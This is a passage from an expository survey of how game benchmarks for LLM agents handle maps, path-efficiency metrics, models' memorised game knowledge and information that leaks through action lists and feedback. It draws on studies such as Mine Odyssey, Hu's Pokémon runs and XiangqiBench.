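Zhao and colleagues also had people play with the local view, and the players succeeded in 90% of games and took 20.6 steps on average. With the same view, GPT-4.1's success rate was almost 17 percentage points lower. With the whole maze visible, the model succeeded in 93.3% of games and averaged 19.5 steps, which could be mistaken for human-level exploration if compared directly with the people's results.

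### The world map in Mine Odyssey

Most benchmarks have no such switch, because their designers decide in advance what the agent may know about the map. StarDojo, the Stardew Valley benchmark, excludes map data. For Minecraft, *Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a marked map but withholds exact coordinates.

The test uses 30 real places that Minecraft players had rebuilt block by block, including Midtown Manhattan, Buckingham Palace and the Titanic. Each of the 180 tasks names between two and twelve stops, which the agent must visit in order. The agent receives screenshots from the character's point of view and writes short programs to turn, walk and open doors. It has 500 decisions and six hours, and the game keeps running while the agent decides what to do. A verifier checks the character's position once a second. A stop counts when the character comes within 3.5 blocks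 of it at roughly the right height, so standing on the wrong floor earns no credit. The agent must also declare that it has finished.

The default settings for maps and navigation are:

| Information or aid | Setting |
|---|---|
| Full-screen world map with markers for the stops | On |
| Markers in the character's own view | On, within 32 blocks |
| Exact coordinates of the stops | Off |
| Minimap and display of the character's position | Off |
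| Teleporting to a marker | Off |
| Automatic navigation | Off |

An agent that opens the map can see roughly where each stop is, but it still has to explore to work out how to get there. This may mean finding an entrance, going round a blocked corridor or climbing to another floor.

Hiding exact coordinates has a limited effect when the agent can write code. In Ueno Park, Gemini 3.8 Flash measured the distance in pixels between its position on the map and the marker for its next stop, converted this into estimated coordinates and set off towards them. Cao and colleagues note that the model had not calibrated the map's scale, and they do not establish that it arrived. This is hardly cheating, since a person could make the same estimate with a ruler. But a designer who shows such an agent a marked map should assume that it can work out approximate coordinates.

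GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.9%, and Claude Opus 5 completed 50.6%. The other five models each completed fewer than half. Astra led Opus 5.5 by 8.8 points outdoors and 18.2 points indoors. An overhead map is presumably less helpful indoors because rooms lie on top of one another.

In more than half of the failed attempts, the agent never reached the first stop. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3-flash, this happened in 48% to 56% of all tasks, even though the map marked the place they were looking for. In the White House, DeepSeek and Astra came through the same doorway and found the passage blocked. Astra went back, took another hallway and reached the Queen's Bedroom in 2.4 minutes. DeepSeek kept searching the nearby rooms for 142.7 minutes, until it ran out of decisions. In Hagia Sophia, Claude Opus 5 walked towards a closed door and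 then walked away, although an opening to the stairs was visible on its right. Astra turned to look and found the stairs.

### Which aids the ablations changed

Cao and colleagues reran the benchmark with DeepSeek and GLM under six changed conditions. The table gives the change in success rate in percentage points:

| Change | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3-flash |
|---|---|---|
| Position display, minimap and markers at any distance | +6.1 | +4.0 |
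| Six camera directions in one picture | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Camera behind the character | +4.5 | +4.0 |
| Route drawn on the ground | −2.8 | 0.0 |
| Midnight, with a torch | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| Rain | −3.9 | −2.2 |

Only the first and fourth conditions add information about where things are. The first combines three aids, so it is unclear whether the minimap, the position display or the distant markers helped. Together they improved the success rate little more than moving the camera behind the character did.

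The route painted on the ground did not raise either model's success rate, although it should have been the bigger shortcut, since a pathfinding program had already worked out the way. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that recognising guidance and acting on it are different abilities. LiveCraft's Macro tools raised scores far more, but they also carried out much of the walking and mining, whereas the painted route left every step to the agent.

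These differences are small: DeepSeek's 6.1 points are 11 tasks out of 180. The changes listed for GLM imply a default success rate of about 18% or 19%, but the rate in the main results is 15.6%, a gap as large as several of the effects. Both models were also among the weakest in the study. A stronger model might follow a painted route easily or not need one.

The world map and its markers stayed on in all six conditions, so the ablations measure what extra aids contribute to an agent that already has a marked map. Measuring how much the map itself raises the score would require running the same tasks without it.

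### Success weighted by path length

Two agents can both find the shop when one walks straight to it and the other crosses the whole farm first. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed a measure that separates them, called success weighted by path length, or SPL. For each task, let S be 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, L the length of the shortest route and P the length of the route the agent took. Then

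SPL = average of S × L / max(P, L)

over all tasks. A failure scores 0, a success by the shortest route scores 1, and a success by a route twice as long scores 0.5. An agent that succeeds half the time by perfect routes gets the same SPL as one that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary, so SPL needs the plain success rate beside it.

Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful routes. For Mine Odyssey, the figures are:

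| Model | Success | SPL | Efficiency when successful | Decisions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.6% | 53.7% | 63% | 106 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.9% | 50.4% | 68% | 251 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | 50.6% | 24.3% | 48% | 243 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.9% | 22.9% | 52% | 306 |
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 35.0% | 7.8% | 22% | 219 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.7% | 16.9% | 63% | 410 |
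| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 23.9% | 11.6% | 49% | 362 |
| Grok 4.6 | 17.2% | 7.8% | 46% | 402 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 15.6% | 5.7% | 37% | 358 |

Opus 5.5 completed fewer tasks than Astra but took somewhat more direct routes when it succeeded, which may be because Astra also completed harder tasks, on which any agent would take a less direct route. Claude Opus 5's results are the clearest example of what SPL adds to success rate. With more reasoning effort, its success rate rose by less than half, while its SPL tripled. Its average distance per task, including failures, fell from 4,454 blocks to 2,020.

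SPL can also show the effect of a map when the success rate cannot. If the target in the 49×49 illustration is 14 tiles south of the start, the agent with coordinates walks 14 tiles and scores 1. The sweeping agent goes all the way east, moves seven tiles south, returns all the way west and reaches the target on move 98. Both agents succeed, but the sweeping agent scores 14/98, or 0.14.

That low score is partly unfair to the searcher, who could not have known that the target was nearby. The shortest route is worked out from the whole map. In Mine Odyssey, a search program computes it from the game's geometry. An agent without a map therefore can't be expected to reach an SPL of 1, even if it searches perfectly. Anderson and colleagues considered 0.5 a good score in a reasonably complex unfamiliar building, and suggested measuring people's SPL on the same tasks to set a more reliable standard.

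*Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that the measure also ignores time an agent spends pausing or turning on the spot. Gemini's successful routes were as efficient as Astra's, but Gemini used nearly four times as many decisions per task and spent over half of them staying in one place for long periods, often rereading the map and opening menus. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) notes that SPL scores are not comparable between sets of tasks with very different route lengths, because a small detour lowers the score much more on a short route.

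To measure exploration directly, Anderson and colleagues suggest coverage, the fraction of an unfamiliar place that an agent covers within a fixed path length. In the illustration, the sweeping agent has seen 46% of the map after 150 moves, wherever the target is. An agent with coordinates that stops after 42 moves has seen at most 14%. Reporting coverage next to success would make it obvious that the second agent had not explored.

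### Exact position in simulated buildings

Coordinates help an agent only if it can relate them to its own position. Researchers in embodied navigation, which trains agents to find their way through simulated buildings, have tested how much each piece of information helps. In their PointGoal task, the agent starts in an unfamiliar house and must go to a point such as "5 metres north, 2 metres west". The agent traditionally has a perfect sensor for its own position and heading.

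In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) gave agents only that sensor and the goal's coordinates. The agents had no camera or sense of touch, yet they reached the goal in 95.1% of trials in houses they had never visited. They learned to follow walls and to infer a collision when they did not move as expected. An earlier agent with a depth camera, trained on more data, succeeded in 94.0% of trials. The camera mainly made routes shorter, with an SPL of 83.0% compared with 62.9% for the blind agents. A high success rate on this task is therefore not evidence that an agent can see or search its surroundings.

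Taking away the position sensor lowers the success rate. *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents* (2020) compares agents trained with and without information about their own position, and success falls from 94.8% to 9.9%. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation*, Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) report a larger drop, from 99.6% to 0.3%, but their harder setting also made the agent's movements and sensors unreliable. They raised the best result in that setting from 64.5% to 71.7% by having the agent estimate its own movement from successive images.

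A typical game agent would lose less than these drops suggest. An agent sent to a point "5 metres north" cannot tell when to stop unless it can tell how far north it has gone, but an agent looking for a shop can recognise the building when it sees it. In a game, the character's own coordinates mainly help the agent with memory and control. They become shortcut information when the observation also gives the coordinates of a target the agent has not found.

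A full map adds little once an agent knows its own position and the goal's. In *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022), an agent with perfect position information but no map succeeded 99.8% of the time, with an SPL (success weighted by path length) of 80%. A planner with the complete floor plan scored 84%. The best earlier result without perfect position information was 63%, so knowing the two positions helped more in this task than knowing where the walls were.

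*MultiON* (Wani, Patel and colleagues, 2020) uses a design that game benchmarks could copy. The agent must find and visit several coloured cylinders in a given order. One version of the agent starts with a complete map that includes the cylinders, a second has a map that fills in only as it looks around, and a third has no map. The difference in performance between the first two comes from not having to search, and the difference between the last two comes from having a reliable record of what the agent has already seen. Even agents with these maps did relatively poorly when the list was long, so a map can make a test of exploration much easier without making the whole task easy.

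### Choosing which part of the map to hide

A designer can also show everything except the facts that the test is about. *QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this in a game like Among Us, in which five crew members try to identify one impostor. It tests whether agents make truthful, well-supported claims about one another. Each agent gets a picture of all ten rooms that marks its own position and tasks but not the other players. It sees the others only when they are in the same room or entering or leaving it. Showing every player's live position would reveal who was near a body, which the floor plan does not.

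When Yuan and colleagues removed the floor plan and the picture of the current room, leaving only text, GPT-5.5's task efficiency fell from 78.6% to 74.8%, and the average game length rose from 18.2 to 20.6 time steps. The text still listed neighbouring rooms and the time needed to reach them, so the drop probably came mostly from losing the wider layout, which had helped agents plan their routes in this game. Agents made false statements about where they had been and whom they had seen whether or not they had the pictures.

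*LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) always gives the model its own coordinates and a text grid in which question marks stand for unseen cells. The program fills in the grid as the model moves, so the model doesn't have to remember the map but must still choose where to look next. This isolates exploration better than showing only the nearby cells, which also tests memory.

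A third possibility is to make the agent use up a resource to see more. In the grid game of *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, the agent normally sees a 5×5 window and must find three key fragments and a door. It can scan a wider area for one step, but this uses energy. Moves fail more often when energy is low, so the agent has to judge whether a wider view is worth the energy.

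GPT-5 mini spent more of its early turns on scanning and similar probes than the other leading models did. On the largest grid, ten tiles by ten, its wins took an average of 41.7 steps, while the averages for GPT-5.2 and the two Gemini 3 models ranged from 52.7 to 85.2. But it won only 30% of those games, while Gemini 3 Pro won 38%. The step counts leave out failed games, so they may partly reflect which games each model won. The game also had misleading observations, spreading hazards and sudden teleports, so it is hard to say how much the scanning itself helped.

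*StarBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on battles from the role-playing game Honkai: Star Rail, and it lets them request help and records when they do. Before each battle, the agent may ask one question, which a second model answers from a fixed collection of wikis and player guides. The help is advice on fighting, but a designer could offer a map in the same way.

Before boss fights, Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for advice 22.5% of the time, GPT-4o mini 52.5% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.5%. Across five bosses, with eight attempts at each, the option to ask raised Claude's success rate from 75% to 85% and Gemini's from 7.5% to 10%, but lowered GPT-4o mini's from 90% to 80%. Zhang and colleagues report larger benefits by comparing each attempt that used advice with the attempt just before it. That method probably overstates the benefit, because the models usually asked about a boss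 after losing to it, and an agent that has just lost will often do better next time even without advice. In a test with an optional map, a fairer comparison would give the map to a random half of the agents that asked for it.

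## What the model already knows about the game

Walkthrough knowledge is what a model remembers about a particular game from its training data. Popular games have walkthroughs, wikis and annotated maps online, and a model trained on those pages may know which town comes next before it gets there. Withholding a map therefore achieves little if the model has already read where places are, such as the shop on the farm.

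In the notation of partial observability, split the game state s into a part m that is the same in every copy of the game, such as the map and the story, and a part x that changes during play, such as the character's position. Write θ for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The agent then acts according to

π_θ(a|h)

The observation interface can keep the map out of the agent's history, but it doesn't change the model's weights. If the training data described the map, the agent's choices can depend on places it has never visited. This cannot happen if the game generates a new map for each run, or if nobody had written about the map before training ended.

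### An item named 141 turns early

In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Qingze Hu (2026) tried to repeat Anthropic's FireRed result with the same model, Claude Fable 5. Hu had looked at nine open-source Pokémon harnesses, and only one showed the model screenshots alone.

In Hu's own harness, the model receives one screenshot and the text of its notes each turn. It can press buttons with one tool and rewrite the notes with another. Every 20 turns, the model summarises its recent history and the harness discards the old screenshots. In the prompt, Hu tells the model to trust only the screen and its notes, and includes the instruction "Do NOT rely on your memorized knowledge of Pokemon games". Hu published the code, every frame and the logs, which contain summaries of the model's reasoning.

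The agent, playing a Chinese fan translation, won the first of the game's eight badges on turn 1,785, at a cost of $65.40. It had reached the next route when the run ended at 2,000 turns. Hu says the game never paused while the model was thinking, but the in-game clock advanced only about 19 minutes in a session of almost seven hours, so the game may have paused. Whether it paused matters little in Pokémon. The run supports the first part of Anthropic's claim, but it is a single run covering only the opening of the game.

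Hu then read the logs. On turn 78, just after choosing its first Pokémon, the agent wrote in its notes that its rival would pick Charmander and start a battle. It also planned to go north to Viridian City, collect "Oak's Parcel" at the shop and take it back to Professor Oak. The game did not mention the parcel until turn 219. The agent also used English town names throughout, although the screen showed the names in Chinese.

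The model must have learned the parcel's name in training, even if the reasoning summaries leave things out. *TALES* (2025), a suite of text adventures, includes a similar example from Zork, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet expressed concern about a "grue" before one had appeared in the game's text. Neither example shows how much the memory helped. Knowing the parcel's name saves no turns in FireRed, because the shop clerk gives it to anyone who walks in, but knowing which town and building to go to next could save many.

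### Sapphire, Crystal and a fan-made game

Hu ran the same model on three other Pokémon games, all in Chinese:

| Game | Turns | Furthest point | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FireRed | 2,000 | First badge, then the next route | $73.50 |
| Sapphire | 2,000 | First badge, then the second gym leader | $93.87 |
| Crystal | 763, with restarts | The first route | Not given |
| Team Rocket Edition | 2,000 | Middle of the first mission | $113.44 |

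Sapphire is an official game set in a different region, Hoenn. *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* reports that the agent won its first badge at about turn 1,110. Before that fight, it had already written down events that would follow, including a robbery, a letter to deliver and a boat trip. It also called the game Ruby, the sister version with different villains, throughout the run and never checked. Hu let the model decide what its notes should contain and removed the advice to press at most five buttons at a time, and credits the faster progress mainly to these changes to the harness. The speed therefore does not mean that the model remembered Hoenn better than FireRed's region.

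The Crystal run never got past Route 29, the first road out of the starting town. It restarted from the beginning several times but kept its notes. The agent knew it had to go west to Cherrygrove City and worked out that it could jump down ledges but not climb them. It still failed to find the way through. Hu attributes this to the model's vaguer memory of Crystal's region.

That explanation is doubtful. When Ashok and colleagues quizzed frontier models, the models recalled the steps of Pokémon Crystal's story almost perfectly, but less than 30% of the steps in two fan-made Pokémon games. A walkthrough may direct a player west to Cherrygrove without listing which tiles to walk on. If so, withholding the map still tests whether the agent can find its own way around obstacles, even in a game the model remembers.

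The fourth game, Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, is a fan-made version of FireRed released in January 2026, with a new story in which the player joins the villains. Hu, in *The Brave Wanderer*, compares it with the FireRed run:

| Measure | FireRed | Team Rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in hours of human play (Hu's estimate) | 2.5 to 3 | 0.7 to 1 |
| Uses of the word "blocked" by the model | 264 | 905 |
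| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Tokens the model wrote | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Repeated frames | 8% | 11% |
| Updates to the notes | 68 | 66 |

The agent covered roughly a third as much of the game, measured by how long a person would take. It could still use menus, fight and keep notes, and after losing to another recruit it planned a rematch and won. But it often got lost. On turn 456 it walked past a building that it said looked like a Pokémon Center. On turn 1,570 a quest sent it to the Pokémon Center on that island, but it went back to its base instead. Near the end of the run, it was still guessing in its notes where the building might be.

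Hu thinks the agent is weakest at turning pictures into a map. The harness may also contribute to the problem, since it discards pictures every 20 turns and the agent could only have kept the building's location by writing it down at the time.

### Less familiar, or just harder

Hu warns that the two games differ in more than how well the model knows them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that knowledge. Team Rocket Edition begins in a warehouse maze that is much harder to navigate than FireRed's opening town. A player who knew neither game would probably also progress more slowly in the maze.

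Measuring progress in hours of human play partly accounts for this, since a difficult maze also slows people down. But Hu's estimates are rough, and their ranges are consistent with a gap of 2.5 to 4.5 times. The count of "blocked" also relies on the model's own reports, because the harness does not record collisions. The model used the word 3.4 times as often in total but only about 1.9 times as often per token, so some of the increase may be because it wrote more.

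It is also unclear whether the two changes made for Sapphire stayed in place for Team Rocket Edition. Hu says the harness was the same as in FireRed, but the Sapphire run came between the FireRed and Team Rocket Edition runs. If the changes did stay, they should have helped the agent in Team Rocket Edition. Some of the agent's memories were also still useful in the fan-made game. Its warehouse comes from the original FireRed, and the agent recalled that the original had doors with passwords.

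Hu's proposed control is to play official FireRed with its map rearranged. The graphics, controls and battles would stay the same, but going north from the first town might no longer lead to Viridian City. Hu called this the next experiment in the series but had apparently not published a result by early December 2026.

Even that control would need a comparison with players who have no memory of the game, in case the new map is harder. With people who have never played Pokémon as the newcomers, the calculation would be

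effect of memory = [model(original) − model(rearranged)] − [newcomer(original) − newcomer(rearranged)]

Each term is average progress in the same number of turns. The second bracket subtracts any progress that a player who remembers neither map loses because of the new layout. Several runs of each kind would be necessary because, after modest changes to the harness, the Sapphire and FireRed runs differed by nearly 700 turns in how long they took to reach the first badge.

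The result would still combine two effects, because on a rearranged map the model loses the benefit of correct memories and is also misled by wrong ones. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives an example of the second from Gemini's run of Pokémon Blue. A thirsty guard in that game wants a drink from a vending machine, but in the FireRed remake he wants tea, an item that Blue does not contain. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly searched for the tea and lost many hours. A model with no memory of either game might have solved the problem sooner.

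Controlled studies outside commercial video games face similar difficulties. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) compares positions that probably resemble the training data with positions that probably do not. Models played decently on the familiar positions and much less reliably on the unfamiliar ones. But the unfamiliar positions may also be tactically harder, and according to the paper, this confound could not be fully removed.

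*PhysGym* (2025) controls prior knowledge more directly. Models run simulated experiments to discover a physical law, and the benchmark gives them one of four levels of background information about the same problem. With less information, every model ran more experiments. Success rates also fell substantially on the hardest problems, which have seven to nine variables. Hiding information a model could recognise can therefore make it explore more, which a test of exploration needs, but can also make the problem harder to solve.

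### Asking the model to forget

Telling the model not to use its memory is easy but unreliable. Hu's instruction did not stop Fable 5 from writing down the parcel. For Gemini's second run of Pokémon Blue, the prompt included an instruction to act as a complete newcomer. According to Google's report, this worked at least partly, since Gemini avoided several mix-ups with other Pokémon games. The instruction may also have kept Gemini from using helpful knowledge in a few important places. Neither project compared otherwise identical runs with and without the instruction.

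Hu argues that no instruction of this kind could fully work, because a model needs memory to recognise a dialogue box or a health bar. A prompt would have to separate that general knowledge from knowledge of the specific game, and the model might not be able to tell which it was using.

Researchers can check what a model remembers about a game before they test it. In *OmniGameArena*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed a model screenshots from several benchmarks. It recognised four of BALROG's six games and every game in lmgame-Bench and Orak. It recognised none of the twelve games the team had built, although it could describe how half of them worked. It may have inferred this from the screenshots rather than from having seen the games in training, since a picture of a runner, some obstacles and a finish line makes the rules fairly obvious.

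Such checks detect knowledge but don't measure its effect on the score. In *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of adventure games, GPT-4o gave memorised or invented details in three of its ten answers about specific situations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave none, yet it played better. In one case GPT-4o knew what to do but failed to do it in the game.

For lmgame-Bench, Hu and colleagues tested whether models that had memorised more of a game also played it better. In the courtroom game Ace Attorney, models that reproduced the script more closely tended to play better. In Super Mario Bros., models' ability to put frames in the right order had no significant relationship with their performance rankings. This difference makes sense because remembering the right piece of evidence can win an argument in Ace Attorney, while a Mario player who remembers where a pipe is must still time the jump.

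### What it costs to change the game

Renaming objects is the easiest change to make, and it leaves the rules, the map and their difficulty unchanged. *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (2025) found that the words "tower defense" made models use terms from the game Plants vs. Zombies, even when those terms conflicted with the rules the models had been given. The researchers redesigned the game to remove such cues.

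Changing a game's name and symbols may not stop models from recognising it, however. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) replaced the X and O of tic-tac-toe with B and W and left out the game's name. Models played about as well as before, but they often recognised tic-tac-toe from the rules. They could therefore have been using memorised strategies, reasoning about the board, or both.

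Renaming can also remove information that has nothing to do with a walkthrough. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) has a language model work out the rules of small simulated worlds from recorded play. Replacing meaningful names with uninformative labels lowered performance across the worlds tested. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) makes a similar change to pictures. It uses a vision-language model to pick out useful moments from a learning agent's past, and the agent learned more slowly when the model was shown keys drawn as lava or objects covered in abstract patterns. A drop in the score after such a change may only show that the model could no longer tell a key from a door, which people would also have trouble doing.

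Changing the geography keeps those ordinary meanings, but someone has to edit the map, make sure the player can still finish the game, and update any checkpoints that depend on positions. The designer also has to decide whether misleading memories are part of the test. If the new map looks exactly like the old one, an agent that explores well may still walk confidently in the wrong direction because nobody told it the map had changed. A line in the prompt saying so would reduce this problem.

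Fan-made games save the designer most of that work, and they can be as long and complicated as official ones. But their difficulty differs from that of official games and fewer people have played them, so a reliable human baseline is harder to get. They also become less useful as players write guides to them. VideoGameBench tries to prevent preparation by keeping some of its games secret, but acknowledges that guides and videos exist for virtually every video game and may enter a model's training data anyway.

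Generated levels can be new in every run. NetHack, for example, builds a different dungeon for each game, so a guide can explain what the monsters do but can't show where the next stairs are. Generating entire games leaves the model with less prior knowledge it can use, but creates more opportunities for mistakes. *GENSTRAT* (2026), which generates strategy games, needed automatic checks for 19 kinds of mismatch between the rulebook and the program. Another model rebuilt each game from its rulebook, which turned up 82 possible problems in 50 games. After corrections, the researchers reran 542 matches across 34 games. In full reruns of four games where errors seemed most likely to matter, no model moved more than one place in the rankings.

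### New games and newer models

A fair test of unfamiliar games should include the strongest models, because they may learn quickly enough to manage without a walkthrough. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with hidden and sometimes perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, while hard work does not. Each agent plays a game five or ten times. In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts, but the hidden rule stays the same.

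Claude Opus 5.5's best attempts averaged 80.1 on the benchmark's normalised scale, compared with 84.3 for the top human player and 75.1 for the top five. Its average over all attempts was 61.0, higher than the top player's 53.5. The models were evidently learning from play. Claude Opus 5's scores rose by 11.4 points from its first few attempts to its last few when it had complete records of earlier attempts, and fell by 5.1 when it didn't. Agents could learn more slowly when the details changed between attempts, and weaker models tended to slow down more.

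This ability has improved quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of purpose-made visual games that come without instructions. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that every frontier model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its hidden reasoning between calls. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, adds that the model generally used fewer actions than the human baseline on levels it completed.

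These results suggest that models can play games they have not memorised, but they are weaker evidence that models can find their way through a large unfamiliar world. Learn2Play Bench describes its games in words and lists the available actions. Ashok and colleagues point out that the ARC-AGI-3 games are fully observable, so the agent never has to search for a distant town. Hu's Team Rocket run tests that kind of search, but it is only one run of one model.

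### Human players know things too

People also bring what they already know to a new game. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3 and found that they drew on prior knowledge even there. Someone who has played one Pokémon game starts the next knowing that tall grass hides wild creatures and that they can heal their team in the building with the red roof. Removing this knowledge from a model would leave it with less knowledge of games than most human players have.

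Using remembered facts well is also a skill. An agent has to recognise which game it is playing, recall the relevant facts and notice when they don't match the screen, which Gemini failed to do with the tea. Someone who asks an agent to finish FireRed, or to use a popular piece of software, will be glad if it already knows how the game or software works. On this view, testing a model without its knowledge is as artificial as testing it without its usual tools.

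The argument is stronger for some kinds of knowledge than for others. Knowing that shops sell seeds helps an agent on any farm, while knowing that this shop is at (41, 20) helps only on this one. A person playing FireRed for the first time has only the first kind of knowledge, so comparing that person with Fable 5 doesn't show much about which of them explores better. A comparison with an experienced player would be fairer, but it would measure how well both can follow a route they already know.

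The model's skill with menus, battles and notes carried over from FireRed to Team Rocket Edition, but its ability to find the next destination carried over much less. Hu therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that the FireRed result cannot predict how the model would play a game it has not memorised. To measure both general skill and navigation, a designer could run each model on the official game and on a version with a new map, then publish the two scores separately.

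## Information that slips in through action lists and feedback

A designer who withholds the farm's map has to keep it out of every message the agent receives. Besides the screenshot or description that a benchmark's paper calls the observation, the harness sends lists of available commands, error messages and tool results, all of which enter the agent's history. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "observation leakage" for including information the agent should not have, and calls it a common design mistake that inflates scores.

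Suppose the screenshot shows only grass and a tree, but the list of commands includes "enter seed shop (north)". The command gives away the direction of the shop. If the agent tries to go east and the harness returns "blocked by river in 9 tiles", the message reveals a river that is off the screen.

The interface leaks a hidden fact if two game states that differ only in that fact produce the same declared observation but differ in anything else the software sends. A designer can test for this without running a model. With the two farms whose opening screenshots match but whose shops lie in different directions, the designer starts both games, sends the same key presses to each and compares every character that comes back. The messages should be identical until a shop comes into view. This test finds only leaks of the facts that the designer thought to vary.

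### Lists of legal moves

Many harnesses list the legal moves so that a model doesn't waste turns on illegal ones. In tic-tac-toe, the legal moves are just the empty squares, so the list adds no fact that the board doesn't show. It can still help, because it saves the model from working out which squares are empty. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a language model trained on the game had an average return of 0.75 with the list and 0.45 without it.

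In a text adventure, a list of valid commands can also reveal hidden facts, because a command like "open trapdoor" is valid only if there is a trapdoor. *TALES* separates privileged information, which a player cannot get within the game, from domain information, which a player must discover by exploring. It treats the list of currently valid commands as privileged because the game program computes and checks it. General command templates are domain information, since a player can get them by typing "help".

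The small model Qwen3-8B scored 18% on the suite's TextWorld cooking games with a minimal prompt. It scored 28% to 32% with prompts that added command templates and, in some cases, rules of the game world. It scored 39% with a prompt that listed the working commands each turn. BALROG's prompt includes both templates and rules, so its TextWorld scores are not directly comparable with those from the minimal prompt.

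Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, deliberately removed the lists of legal moves. For each of 145 text games from the TextArena collection, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a program to check whether a move was legal. The program could have copied its answers from a list like the one in the original chess game, which opened with all 20 legal first moves. They also removed the lists because they thought that agents in the real world often have to find out what is allowed by trying things.

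Without the lists, the programs still proposed only legal moves in test runs of all 145 games. For the 32 games that Lou and colleagues chose for fuller testing, writing a program took an average of 14.5 rounds of revision (chess took 64). With its program checking moves, Flash averaged a reward of 0.745 on 16 one-player games, compared with 0.673 on its own and 0.707 for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures measure the benefit of the program. Lou and colleagues don't report how much removing the lists lowered performance and say only that keeping them "gives better results".

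Their programs also got much of the same information by learning the rules from the games' error messages over many trial moves. Their published prompt still includes an instruction to choose from the "valid moves listed in the game information". Where that list was missing, the instruction may have confused every model they tested.

### What a failed move reveals

According to *TALES*, four of its five families of games give specific error messages when a command fails, while ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, does not. An agent can therefore learn the rules faster in some games than in others, even if it reasons equally well in all of them.

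The grid game in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* gives the agent a log alongside its local view. A failed move appears in the log as a slip, and "ENV SHIFT" appears when the environment changes. The paper defends including the log on the grounds that real systems also produce logs, which is reasonable. But in a test of whether agents notice such changes for themselves, they could rely on the "ENV SHIFT" message instead.

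A designer can't remove all feedback of this kind. Wijmans and colleagues' blind agents inferred collisions from failing to move. A person playing the game would also learn that they had walked into a wall, so a sensible limit is to give the agent only the feedback a player would notice, such as the character stopping.

### XiangqiBench's two-by-two ablation

*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) tested how much such aids matter in Chinese chess. Its benchmark, XiangqiBench, has 119 endgames in which the agent can force checkmate against a strong chess program. In the Sighted setting, after every move, the agent receives the board, the legal moves and a position code (a line of text recording where every piece stands). It can query these again, or simulate up to eight moves on a copy of the board, choosing the moves for both sides. If it tries an illegal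 move, the harness returns the list of legal ones.

In the Restricted setting, the agent sees the board once. After that it receives only the moves, captures, check status and piece count, and it can't query the board or simulate. Across 12 models, the share of games won fell from 4.15% to 1.82%.

Chai and colleagues warn that the Restricted setting changed the prompt as well as removing the board, so the missing board may not fully explain the results. The Restricted prompt described the standard opening position, although the first message showed the actual endgame. Of the first-turn moves that the software rejected in this setting, 70.5% would have been legal only from the standard opening, compared with 2.6% in the Sighted setting. The models were apparently often playing from the wrong position. A bug also made the check status read "No" in both settings, even when a king was in check.

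Chai and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment with one shared prompt and a correct check status. They varied whether the harness refreshed the board, position code and legal moves each turn, and whether the agent could make queries and simulate. Each model played three games from each of 20 or 21 positions that it had won at least once in the Sighted setting. The last three columns give the average number of requests per turn:

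| Model | Refreshed | Queries | Games won | Positions won | Moves rejected | Board views | Move lists | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | 48.3% | 17 of 20 | 1.7% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | No | 33.3% | 11 of 20 | 0.7% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | Yes | 35.0% | 14 of 20 | 4.0% | 0.32 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | No | 41.7% | 15 of 20 | 6.9% | – | – | – |
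| GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | 39.7% | 15 of 21 | 0.3% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | No | 25.4% | 10 of 21 | 1.9% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | No | Yes | 34.9% | 13 of 21 | 2.0% | 0.38 | 0.67 | 1.03 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | No | 38.1% | 15 of 21 | 3.6% | – | – | – |

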